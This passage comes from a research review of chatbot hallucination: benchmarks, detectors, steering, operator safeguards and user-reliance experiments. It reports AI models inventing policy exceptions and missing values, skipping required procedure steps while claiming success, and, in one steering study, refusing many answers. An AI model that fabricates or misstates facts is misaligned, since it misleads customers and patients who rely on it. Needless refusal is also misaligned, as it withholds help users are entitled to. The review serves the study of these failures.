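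Two features of the test probably make search look better than it is in ordinary use. First, models without search had to recall exact references from memory, a very difficult task that few users request, so some of the improvement is in citations rather than in the truth of the claims. Second, the test doesn't count errors that come from false or outdated pages. Fan and colleagues define hallucination as a lack of support and treat poor retrieval as a separate problem, so a chatbot that accurately cites last year's policy makes no error by their measure. HalluHard is therefore good evidence that search reduces unsupported claims, but much weaker evidence about how many false statements reach users.

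### Errors that carry into later turns

If the customer with the coat then asks how to return a gift, the model receives the chatbot's invented exception along with the new question, and the software may even use the exception to write the next search query. The search will probably find the page about return labels, but adding that page to the input does not remove the earlier mistake, so the model can combine a real procedure with a rule that does not exist.

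In HalluHard, hallucination rates in law, research and medicine generally rose over the three turns of conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier errors. As evidence, they counted how many of the incorrect references in the first answers to research questions reappeared later. These models had no web search.

| | Incorrect references in the first turn | Repeated later | Share repeated |
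|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 13% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 4% |

Models repeated some incorrect references in later answers, but not most of them. An early error could also lead to later ones without being repeated, for instance by making a false premise seem established. Another possible cause of later errors is that the follow-up questions asked for more specific details, which are harder to get right. To separate these causes, researchers could replace the first answer with a corrected version, ask the same follow-up questions and compare the results. HalluHard does not include this comparison, so it is uncertain how much early errors contribute to later ones.

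Programming conversations showed the opposite trend. They usually began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one special case, which left less room for invented packages. Longer conversations therefore do not necessarily become less reliable, and much depends on whether the later questions widen or narrow the task.

### Noticing that the material is insufficient

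A chatbot with search has to recognise when its parameters do not contain the answer, and then search for it. If the search does not find the answer either, the chatbot has to recognise that and abstain.

Fan and colleagues studied the first kind with 350 short questions, which the models answered without search. Some were about invented things, such as the elevation of the nonexistent Mount Everbriar. Others were about real but obscure works, such as the dimensions of a painting by a lesser-known artist or the identifier of a paper with six citations. The models abstained more often on the invented works than on the obscure ones, where they tended to guess. This may be because the training text contains enough about an obscure work to make a guess look plausible, but not enough to make it right. If the same happens when search is available, models may skip it on the questions where it would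 help most.

The best recent models are fairly good at recognising the second kind of gap, at least in simple tests. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models for evidence about a metric that does not appear in a long document. In results from August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it worked as an agent, so its score is less directly comparable.

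The instructions also matter a great deal. Earn an Honest Dollar, an online marketplace where AI agents buy and sell services, tested whether models invent information that is missing from a web page. The test, described in *Calling the AI bluff*, used pairs of pages that differ by a single row, so only one page in each pair contains the answer. Both pages contain a decoy, such as an old price where the task asks for the current one. The correct response to the incomplete page is "null", meaning no value.

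The company ran 16 models on this task in September 2026, scoring up to 36 incomplete pages for each. The models invented a value 20.2% of the time when instructed to use null for missing values and not to guess, and 70.7% of the time without that instruction.

| Invented values on incomplete pages | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 of 36 | 24 of 36 |
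| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 19 of 36 | 35 of 36 |

The ranking of the models is unreliable because the test used so few pages and only one run, but every model improved. The instruction discouraged guessing and told the model what to return instead. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they invited small models to say "I don't know". Many of the invented values therefore seem to arise because the task appears to demand an answer, and an operator can correct that with a one-sentence instruction.

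The three commercial extraction services in the test received the same instruction. ScrapeGraphAI invented values on 7 of 31 pages, ScrapingBee on 16 of 36 and Firecrawl on 24 of 36. A commercial service can thus fabricate more than a general-purpose model given a plain copy of the page. But these counts cover only the incomplete pages, on which a service that always returned null would get a perfect score. A buyer would also need to know how often each service missed a value that was there.

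A missing price is also relatively easy to detect, because the page either lists the current price or it doesn't. The gap in the returns policy from the shop example is harder to detect, because the policy is the right document and answers most of the question but doesn't mention gifts. The chatbot would have to detect that omission, then decide whether the general 30-day rule covers gifts or whether to refer the customer to staff.

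## Experiments on catching fabrications before they reach the user

In the coat example, the chatbot received the right returns policy and still invented a 60-day limit for gifts. The operator could have caught that answer by checking the draft before displaying it, or made it less likely by changing how the model generates text. Researchers have tested four main kinds of method, which differ in how much computation they need and which errors they miss.

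| Method | What the software does | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples | Asks the same question several times and measures how far the answers disagree | Usually five to ten answers instead of one |
| Verifying claims | Has a second model, or the same model again, compare each claim with evidence | Often several model calls per answer |
| Activation probes | Estimates the risk of error from numbers inside the model | Almost none |
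| Steering | Changes token probabilities or internal numbers during generation | From almost none to about double |

### Comparing repeated answers

A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time, as the chatbot did with Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this to estimate which answers are likely to be wrong. Their method has three steps:

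1. The software samples several answers to the same question, ten in the main experiments.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. The software computes the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers spread over more groups and do so more evenly.

If $p_k$ is the share of the answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

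$$SE=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k .$$

Suppose that ten answers about someone's birthday give one date seven times, a second date twice and a third once. The entropy is then $-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.80$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different dates would give 2.30 nats, and ten identical dates would give zero. The operator chooses a cut-off, and the chatbot abstains or runs a search when the entropy is above it. This version only counts answers. The full version also uses their probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well.

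Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Entropy computed from the exact wording averaged 0.69, because it also rises when a model phrases the same answer in different ways.

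The method's main weakness is that it can't distinguish ten identical false answers from ten identical true ones, because both sets have an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for errors that change from one sample to the next, which they call "confabulations". Kim and colleagues use the word in almost the opposite sense.

Models often repeat the same error across samples. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that for about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on one question set, all ten samples were identical. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven sets of tasks. The share of hallucinated answers for which every sample fell into one group ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on synthetic financial texts. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC between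 0.48 and 0.62, which is close to guessing.

Part of this failure probably came from grouping answers by the similarity of their embeddings, because two sentences that differ by one digit have very similar embeddings. In one example from Pawar and colleagues, the model gives the right day and month but the wrong year. When they scored the same samples with a graded measure instead of grouping them, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial texts and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques. The samples therefore differed more often than the 99% suggests, in details that the grouping ignored.

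Token probabilities can provide further evidence that an answer is fabricated, without more sampling. On finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, a score based on them had an AUROC of 0.72 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.51 for semantic entropy. The score fails when the model assigns a high probability to a false answer. When all the samples agreed, 21–56% of hallucinated answers, depending on the task, had lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer.

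Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because methods of this kind need at least five samples, according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026). The two-sample check in the *Nature* paper takes less compute, but it too can miss errors that the model repeats. Neither would be likely to catch the invented gift exception, because many real shops have one and the model would probably repeat it in most samples.

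### Verifying each claim

Comparing the draft with the returns policy should work better, because the policy does not mention gifts. The software first has to split the draft into claims. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a language model for this, in five steps:

1. It splits each sentence into single claims.
2. It replaces pronouns and incomplete names with full ones.
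3. It restores missing times, causes and comparisons.
4. It adds context that the claim takes for granted.
5. It checks that each claim is specific enough to verify, and revises it if necessary.

The coat reply might be split into two claims, "The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery" and "The shop accepts returns of gifts within 60 days". A verifier then compares each claim with the policy. It should accept the first and reject the second, which the software can delete or send back for rewriting.

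The best current verifiers still make many mistakes. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a system that checks each part of a claim with more than one independent model and accepts a finding of contradiction only if two of them agree. It scored 79.5 out of 100 on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for checking claims against a document, about the same as the best published system. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) sorted the errors of a small, one-billion-parameter verifier. The verifier sometimes accepted a claim because it shared many words with the document. That could easily happen with the gift exception, since the policy also mentions returns, days and items. The verifier also rejected some claims because the document did not state every part of them explicitly.

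A further problem is that a model checking its own draft still relies on the knowledge it used to write it, as Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, tested a pipeline in which one copy of Llama 3.1 answered and two more copies reviewed the answer in turn. They instructed the first copy to answer with full confidence and avoid disclaimers. The 93 prompts were designed to draw out fabrications, for example by requesting a fact sheet about an invented treaty. Three human annotators judged that 10 of the final answers still presented the invented item as real.

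The 95% confidence interval for that failure rate is 6–19%, and the annotators' agreement was below the conventional standard. The labels cover only the final answers, so they don't show how many fabrications the reviewers removed. Gosmar and Dahl's automatic reliability score improved by 6% of its possible range, almost all of it after the first review, so a third model call added very little. Gosmar and Dahl reduced the cost by storing earlier responses and reusing them for similar prompts, which replaced 48% of model calls. This could save money in a busy chatbot, but it could also repeat a stored error to many customers.

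Checking every claim on the web costs the most. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each requiring several searches and model calls. A simple program is enough for some claims. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, found that language models cost about 100 times as much as rule-based tools. Because of their false alarms, the language models were also worth using only in narrow settings, such as where fabricated citations are common or a person reviews the results.

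Combining verifiers can also save money. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) paired a weak verifier with a more reliable but expensive one. The combination kept each of the two kinds of verifier error within a 25% limit on all four question sets, while neither verifier alone met both limits on any set. A 25% limit would be far too high for medical advice.

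### Probes inside the model

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is making an error. Obeso and colleagues built probes for fabricated names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers:

1. They had several open models write long answers full of specific details.
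2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled each detail as supported or unsupported.
3. They trained the probe to predict these labels from the activations.
4. In use, the probe computes a risk score for each token as the model generates it.

The simplest version, a linear probe, estimates the probability that token $i$ belongs to a fabricated detail as

$$p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b),$$

where $h_i$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers set during training, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. This takes almost no extra computing. The activations must be available, though, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary online interface cannot use this method on it directly.

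On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Training small additions to the language model along with the probe raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. These additions can change the model's answers, but an extra term in the training loss kept the changes very small.

Even the best probe caught only about 70% of fabricated details when allowed to flag 10% of genuine ones. If these errors were independent, an answer with 30 genuine details would have about a 96% chance of at least one false alarm. Such a probe could highlight details for a reader to check, but its flags would be a poor reason to block a whole answer. Obeso and colleagues also used their probes to stop the model from answering SimpleQA questions when the risk of hallucination was high. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also blocked about half of the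 correct answers, which they considered impractical.

The labels contained errors. When the researchers inserted known mistakes into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details. The measured scores are therefore uncertain, and better labels might produce better probes.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors under the same conditions on 17 datasets. The table shows AUROC for some of them on question answering and summarising. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's own words were on average. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with further samples, and SAPLMA and MIND are probes.

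| | Further samples | Llama 3.1 8B, questions | Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | Qwen3 14B, questions | Qwen3 14B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy | Yes | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Yes | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| SAPLMA | No | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| MIND | No | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

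The two probes did best on questions, although other probes in the comparison were no better than much simpler methods. Perplexity beat semantic entropy in every column of the table with a fraction of the computation. No detector in the table did well on summaries. Li and colleagues used part of each dataset for training, which gives a supervised probe such as SAPLMA an advantage it might not have on unfamiliar questions. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on activations became less accurate when the test questions came from a different dataset.

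What probes detect is also uncertain. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that activations mainly indicate whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a probe should catch answers that have little connection with anything the model learned, but do worse on false answers that the model produces by the same process as true ones. Such errors are more common on popular topics. The gift exception may be one of them.

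### Steering the answer

The methods described so far look for errors, while steering tries to prevent them. One approach, context-aware decoding, computes each token's probability twice, once with the retrieved document and once without it. It then favours tokens that the document makes more likely. Huang gives a general formula for methods of this type, in which the score of a possible next token $w$ is

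$$s(w)=a\ln p_{+}(w)-b\ln p_{-}(w).$$

Here $p_{+}$ is the probability with the document, $p_{-}$ is the probability without it, and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the correction. Suppose the coat reply has reached "You can return a gift within" and the only possible next tokens are "30" and "60". The model gives "30" a probability of 20% without the policy and 45% with it, so "60" is still more likely. The correction with $a=2$ and $b=1$ raises the probability of "30" to about 73%.

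Generating an answer this way takes up to about twice as much computation. The method can also make an error more likely, because it strengthens whatever the document contains. If the search had found last year's policy, with its 60-day limit, the method would have favoured the outdated answer. Huang therefore recommends testing such methods on misleading passages and on passages that omit the answer, as well as on correct ones.

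Activation steering changes the numbers inside the model instead. Researchers might compare the activations for true and false statements, find a direction in which they differ, and push the activations toward the true side during generation. Once they have found the direction, steering takes little computing. But a model can become more truthful by refusing to answer more questions. *IDEEA* (2026) reports that one such method increased the share of truthful answers from Llama 2 7B, but 31% of all its answers became refusals. The paper's own method chooses a direction to suit each question and largely avoids this problem.

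Steering can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with truth. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested steering on 67 behaviours in three open models and found widespread side effects. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so developers cannot rely on it to predict what else will change. Other methods predicted the effects fairly well, so developers may be able to screen for them before release.

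### The re-test of 14 methods

Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods on the TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions they had labelled for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The methods had access only to the original wording. Seven of the methods rely on an estimate of uncertainty. The table shows their average results, first with labels based on instructions that asked only for an answer, then with labels also based on an instruction inviting "I don't know".

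| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only: average hallucination score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Answer-only: errors missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Answer-only: detected errors corrected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0% |
| "I don't know" invited: average hallucination score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| "I don't know" invited: errors missed | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| "I don't know" invited: detected errors corrected | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

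The methods corrected detected semantic illusions at more than seven times the rate of detected confabulations. This is partly expected, because a confabulation is defined as an error that no rewording or resampling fixed, but the gap also appeared with methods that don't reword the question. Methods that supply outside knowledge did best on confabulations, correcting about 20% of them, but they corrected a larger share of semantic illusions.

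The detectors also gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues count as a failure. This finding is less secure, because the scores varied so much between methods that the difference between 0.61 and 0.54 means little. The labels also apply to questions rather than to individual answers, so some of the flagged answers may have been confident falsehoods, which a detector should flag.

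The results for correction matter more for earlier claims of success, because most papers report a single figure for all errors, and that figure depends heavily on the questions. A method with the average answer-only rates in the table would correct about 13% of all wrong answers on Kim and colleagues' mixture, in which 62% are semantic illusions. On a set where 90% were confabulations, it would correct only about 4%. A reported improvement may therefore come mostly from errors that a better prompt could have fixed, and it may not carry over to obscure facts.

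Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues reviewed, 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge, but most of these had not checked whether the errors disappeared with another wording, instruction or sampling setting. The re-test is also limited, as it covers only two small models and short factual questions. Its most useful result for designers is that the best uncertainty signal depends on the type of error. Activations worked best for detecting confabulations, while comparing samples worked best for correcting semantic illusions.

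### Plausible sentences in the wrong procedure

A chatbot can also go wrong by skipping a step in a procedure. Suppose a customer wants to view a flat and gives their name, and the chatbot replies "Your viewing is booked!" without asking which flat. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, call this a procedural hallucination. The reply is false if no booking exists, but a chatbot can make this kind of error while saying only true things, for example by giving the correct account balance without first doing a required identity check.

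Burdisso and colleagues simulated conversations for 24 tasks in 12 areas, such as hotel bookings and medical appointments, with Gemma 4 31B playing both the customer and the agent. They began with 2,134 conversations that followed the correct procedure. They then replayed each one up to one of four points and inserted an instruction that made the agent go wrong in one of four ways:

- It followed the procedure for a different task.
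- It skipped, repeated or reordered steps.
- It pursued a different goal, such as collecting feedback instead of making a booking.
- It followed a conflicting rule, such as confirming every detail.

This produced 36,278 conversations, including the originals. Thirty people rated a sample of them on how well they followed the procedure, without knowing at first how the researchers had made them. The correct conversations averaged 94 out of 100. Conversations with the three types of error that break the procedure most clearly averaged 14 when the error began at the start and 58 when it began late.

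| Detector | Faulty conversations flagged | Correct conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple models of which turns normally follow each other | 93–95% | 12–16% |
| Five language models reading the whole conversation | 72–83% | 10–30% |
| The same five, with the correct procedure supplied | 93–97% | 17–82% |

The simple detectors learn common sequences of turns from correct conversations and flag an improbable step as it happens. They located the start of the error to within about two turns on average. They did much better than language models that had the whole conversation but not the procedure, probably because nothing in a fluent conversation shows that a required step is missing.

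These results do not show how often deployed chatbots make such errors, because the researchers inserted them all. Real conversations may also vary more than simulated ones, which could cause more false alarms.

### Safeguards around the model

An operator can avoid most of these problems for binding policies by having the model display fixed text instead of writing its own. The shop's staff could approve a text about returns, and the model would only decide when to display it. It might still choose the wrong text, but it could not invent an exception for gifts. The answers would be less flexible, and the customer with the coat might still have to ask staff.

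Blocking unsupported claims allows more flexibility. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), a language model explains structured records and a rule-based program checks its claims against them. Checking 14 claims typically took about nine millionths of a second on one processor core, so nearly all the delay came from the language model. But no claim passed in 24.7% of the explanations by GPT-4o mini and 1.3% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 50 times as much per explanation. *VERITYGATE* therefore recommends a fixed template as a fallback, a minimum number of verified claims, or a stronger model. Rules like these are better suited to checking claims about account balances and delivery dates than claims about a policy written in ordinary prose.

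Tests of complete products often measure something other than fabrication. *Melo* (2026) describes a music recommendation agent used by NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming service. In an offline test, removing the agent's safeguards one by one increased the number of misidentified songs and artists but made the agent faster. In an online trial with about a million users, offering the new playlists raised a measure of retention by over two percentage points. The trial compared users with and without the product, so it cannot show whether the safeguards reduced errors for real users.

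*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) comes closer to the shop's problem. Its customer service agent has triggers for handing a conversation to a person, and filters that identified hallucinated content with over 95% accuracy in stress tests, not in use by customers. Accuracy alone can also mislead, because a filter that approved everything would be 95% accurate if only 5% of the answers in a test were fabricated.

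Handing over to a person works only if something triggers it in time. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes randomised trials that compared automated support with human operators and with an older rule-based chatbot. The chatbot handed over when the customer asked for an operator or pressed an "issue not resolved" button. The customer with the coat would have no reason to press the button, because the invented exception appears to resolve the issue. Trials like these could measure whether handing over prevents fabricated answers if staff also checked a sample of conversations against the company's policies.

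An automatic trigger does not depend on the customer, but it can overwhelm staff with false alarms. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 conversations contain a procedural error, and that the operator's detector, like one of Burdisso and colleagues', catches 93% of them and flags 12% of correct conversations. Staff would receive about 19 real errors and 118 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. An operator could reserve the trigger for subjects where errors are costly, such as refunds, or send doubtful cases to a slower verifier first. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) proposes this kind of escalation for banks, with stricter checks for answers that fail a consistency test.

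Logging helps operators correct the cause of an error as well as the individual answer. The customer service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) records each step from interpreting the question to choosing the final action, so staff can tell whether the search missed a rule or the model failed to apply it. The logs go into a review queue and do not change the live system automatically. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes a more automated process. When the measured hallucination rate passes a limit, software suggests several corrections, tests them on a fixed set of cases with known answers, and tries the successful ones on live traffic.

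However, the measured rate depends on the detector. If the detector misses fabrications that the model repeats consistently, the logged rate will be low even though customers still receive them. Staff can find these errors by regularly checking a random sample of the answers that passed every test.

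## Experiments on how users respond to fabricated answers

When a fabricated answer passes every automatic check, the user may believe it, doubt it or look it up. Researchers study these responses by showing people wrong answers from a chatbot and recording what they do next. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance. Rejecting correct answers is also a problem, because a warning that makes people distrust everything doesn't help them find out what is true.

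*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 user studies and distinguished between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which such studies often mix up. Someone can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

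Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge an answer from its text alone. They paid 301 people in the United States to read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

Of these participants, 122 saw the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they indicated which answers were wrong much better than the explanations did. On the exam questions, people mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. For GPT-3.5, their confidence differed from its accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average.

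The other 179 participants saw explanations of different lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) and 0.57 for a bare answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. There, participants' estimates of the model's accuracy were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

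### Medical decisions with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each conversed with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

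When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people using the models (95% confidence interval 1.45–2.13), which implies a rate of at most about 48%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with no more than 44.2% for the people using them. The chatbot groups and the control group did not differ significantly on this measure.

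Fabrication explains only part of this failure. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information. The models also made errors. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Neither could see the other's reply, so they had no sign that the advice was inconsistent.

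People were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models proposed 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than a random pick from the suggestions. Command R+, which searches the web, mentioned a relevant condition in 73% of conversations, more often than the other two models. Its users still listed the fewest relevant conditions on average.

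Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients, which identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. HalluHard and DIALFORK also used simulated users, so their results may not show how real people would phrase questions or handle the answers. The human participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but the experiment shows that a model's high score on its own answers is not enough to establish that it will help the people using it.

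### Phrases that express doubt

How a chatbot words its confidence strongly affects whether people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave people a simulated trivia task in which they could rely on the model's answer or look up the answer themselves. Participants relied on the model's answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the published rates are multiples of four, so each is probably based on only about 25 decisions.

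Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested expressions of uncertainty with 404 paid participants in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

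People who saw the AI's answers without any expression of doubt got 63.9% of the questions right. The first-person phrases raised this to 72.8% and the impersonal ones to 67.9%, though the latter increase was not statistically significant. People with no AI got 74.2% right. The table shows people's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Participants' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
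|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without any expression of doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without the phrase | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with the phrase | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without the phrase | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with the phrase | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Both phrases reduced overreliance but also made people somewhat less likely to accept correct answers. With the first-person phrase, people gave about 8 more right answers per hundred when the AI was wrong and 3 fewer when it was right. With the impersonal phrase, they gave 15 more when it was wrong and 12 fewer when it was right. These figures are rough estimates because they come from an exploratory analysis of groups of fewer than 100 people.

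The researchers attached the phrases at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. On these figures, adding the first-person phrase at random raises overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of the AI's answers are wrong, and adding the impersonal one does so only if more than about 43% are. To raise accuracy, a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time would need to express doubt mainly about its wrong answers, which is the aim of training methods such as RLCR.

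Expressions of doubt from the AI improved people's answers in this experiment but not in the one by Steyvers and colleagues. One likely reason is that participants in this one could look things up. When an answer began with a first-person expression of doubt, the share of people who reported searching the internet rose from 23% to 34%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which numerical confidence scores made people's trust more accurate but did not improve their decisions. Expressing doubt may therefore help most when users can check the answer elsewhere.

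The first-person phrases also made people less willing to use the system, lowering their average rating from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. This could discourage a company from adopting the more effective wording. Microsoft recommends such phrases in its design guidance, but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with actual users.

### Explanations and citations

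Citations let people check a chatbot's answers, so they could reduce overreliance without lowering trust in correct answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 paid participants in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot.

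| Agreement with the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and slightly increased agreement with right ones. But chatbots normally explain their answers, and when an answer included an explanation, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by only about 6 points, from 82.8% to 76.9%.

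These agreement rates exaggerate the chatbot's influence. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so many participants would have given the same wrong answer without help. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so the number who would have done so is unknown. The differences between the rows are better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the rates themselves.

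Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source in the four tasks that offered them, while 45 did so in all four. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer most of the time, but they answered correctly more often than those who didn't (37.0% compared with 24.2%). Some of this difference may arise because more careful people are more likely to open sources.

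People also seem to overstate how much they check. In the 2024 experiment on expressions of doubt, participants said they had drawn on their own reading of the linked sources for 64–72% of their answers, but they had opened a link for only 31–35%. One participant said that if a link's title agreed with the AI, they assumed the answer was right. Surveys may therefore underestimate how often people skip checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

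The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas many citations in HalluHard did not support the claims attached to them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest that poor sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

Participants also missed errors they could have found just by reading the chatbot's explanation. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. The contradictions helped participants reject wrong answers, but they occurred on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

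### Disclaimers, highlighting and prompts to check

A general disclaimer is the easiest remedy to add. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested one with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three cases, then read an explanation attributed to ChatGPT that argued for a different diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the disclaimer and 15.3% without it.

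This is weaker evidence against disclaimers than the paper's title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubled them. The students gave the AI's advice little weight even without a warning, so there was little overreliance to reduce. The researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so following the advice was not necessarily a mistake.

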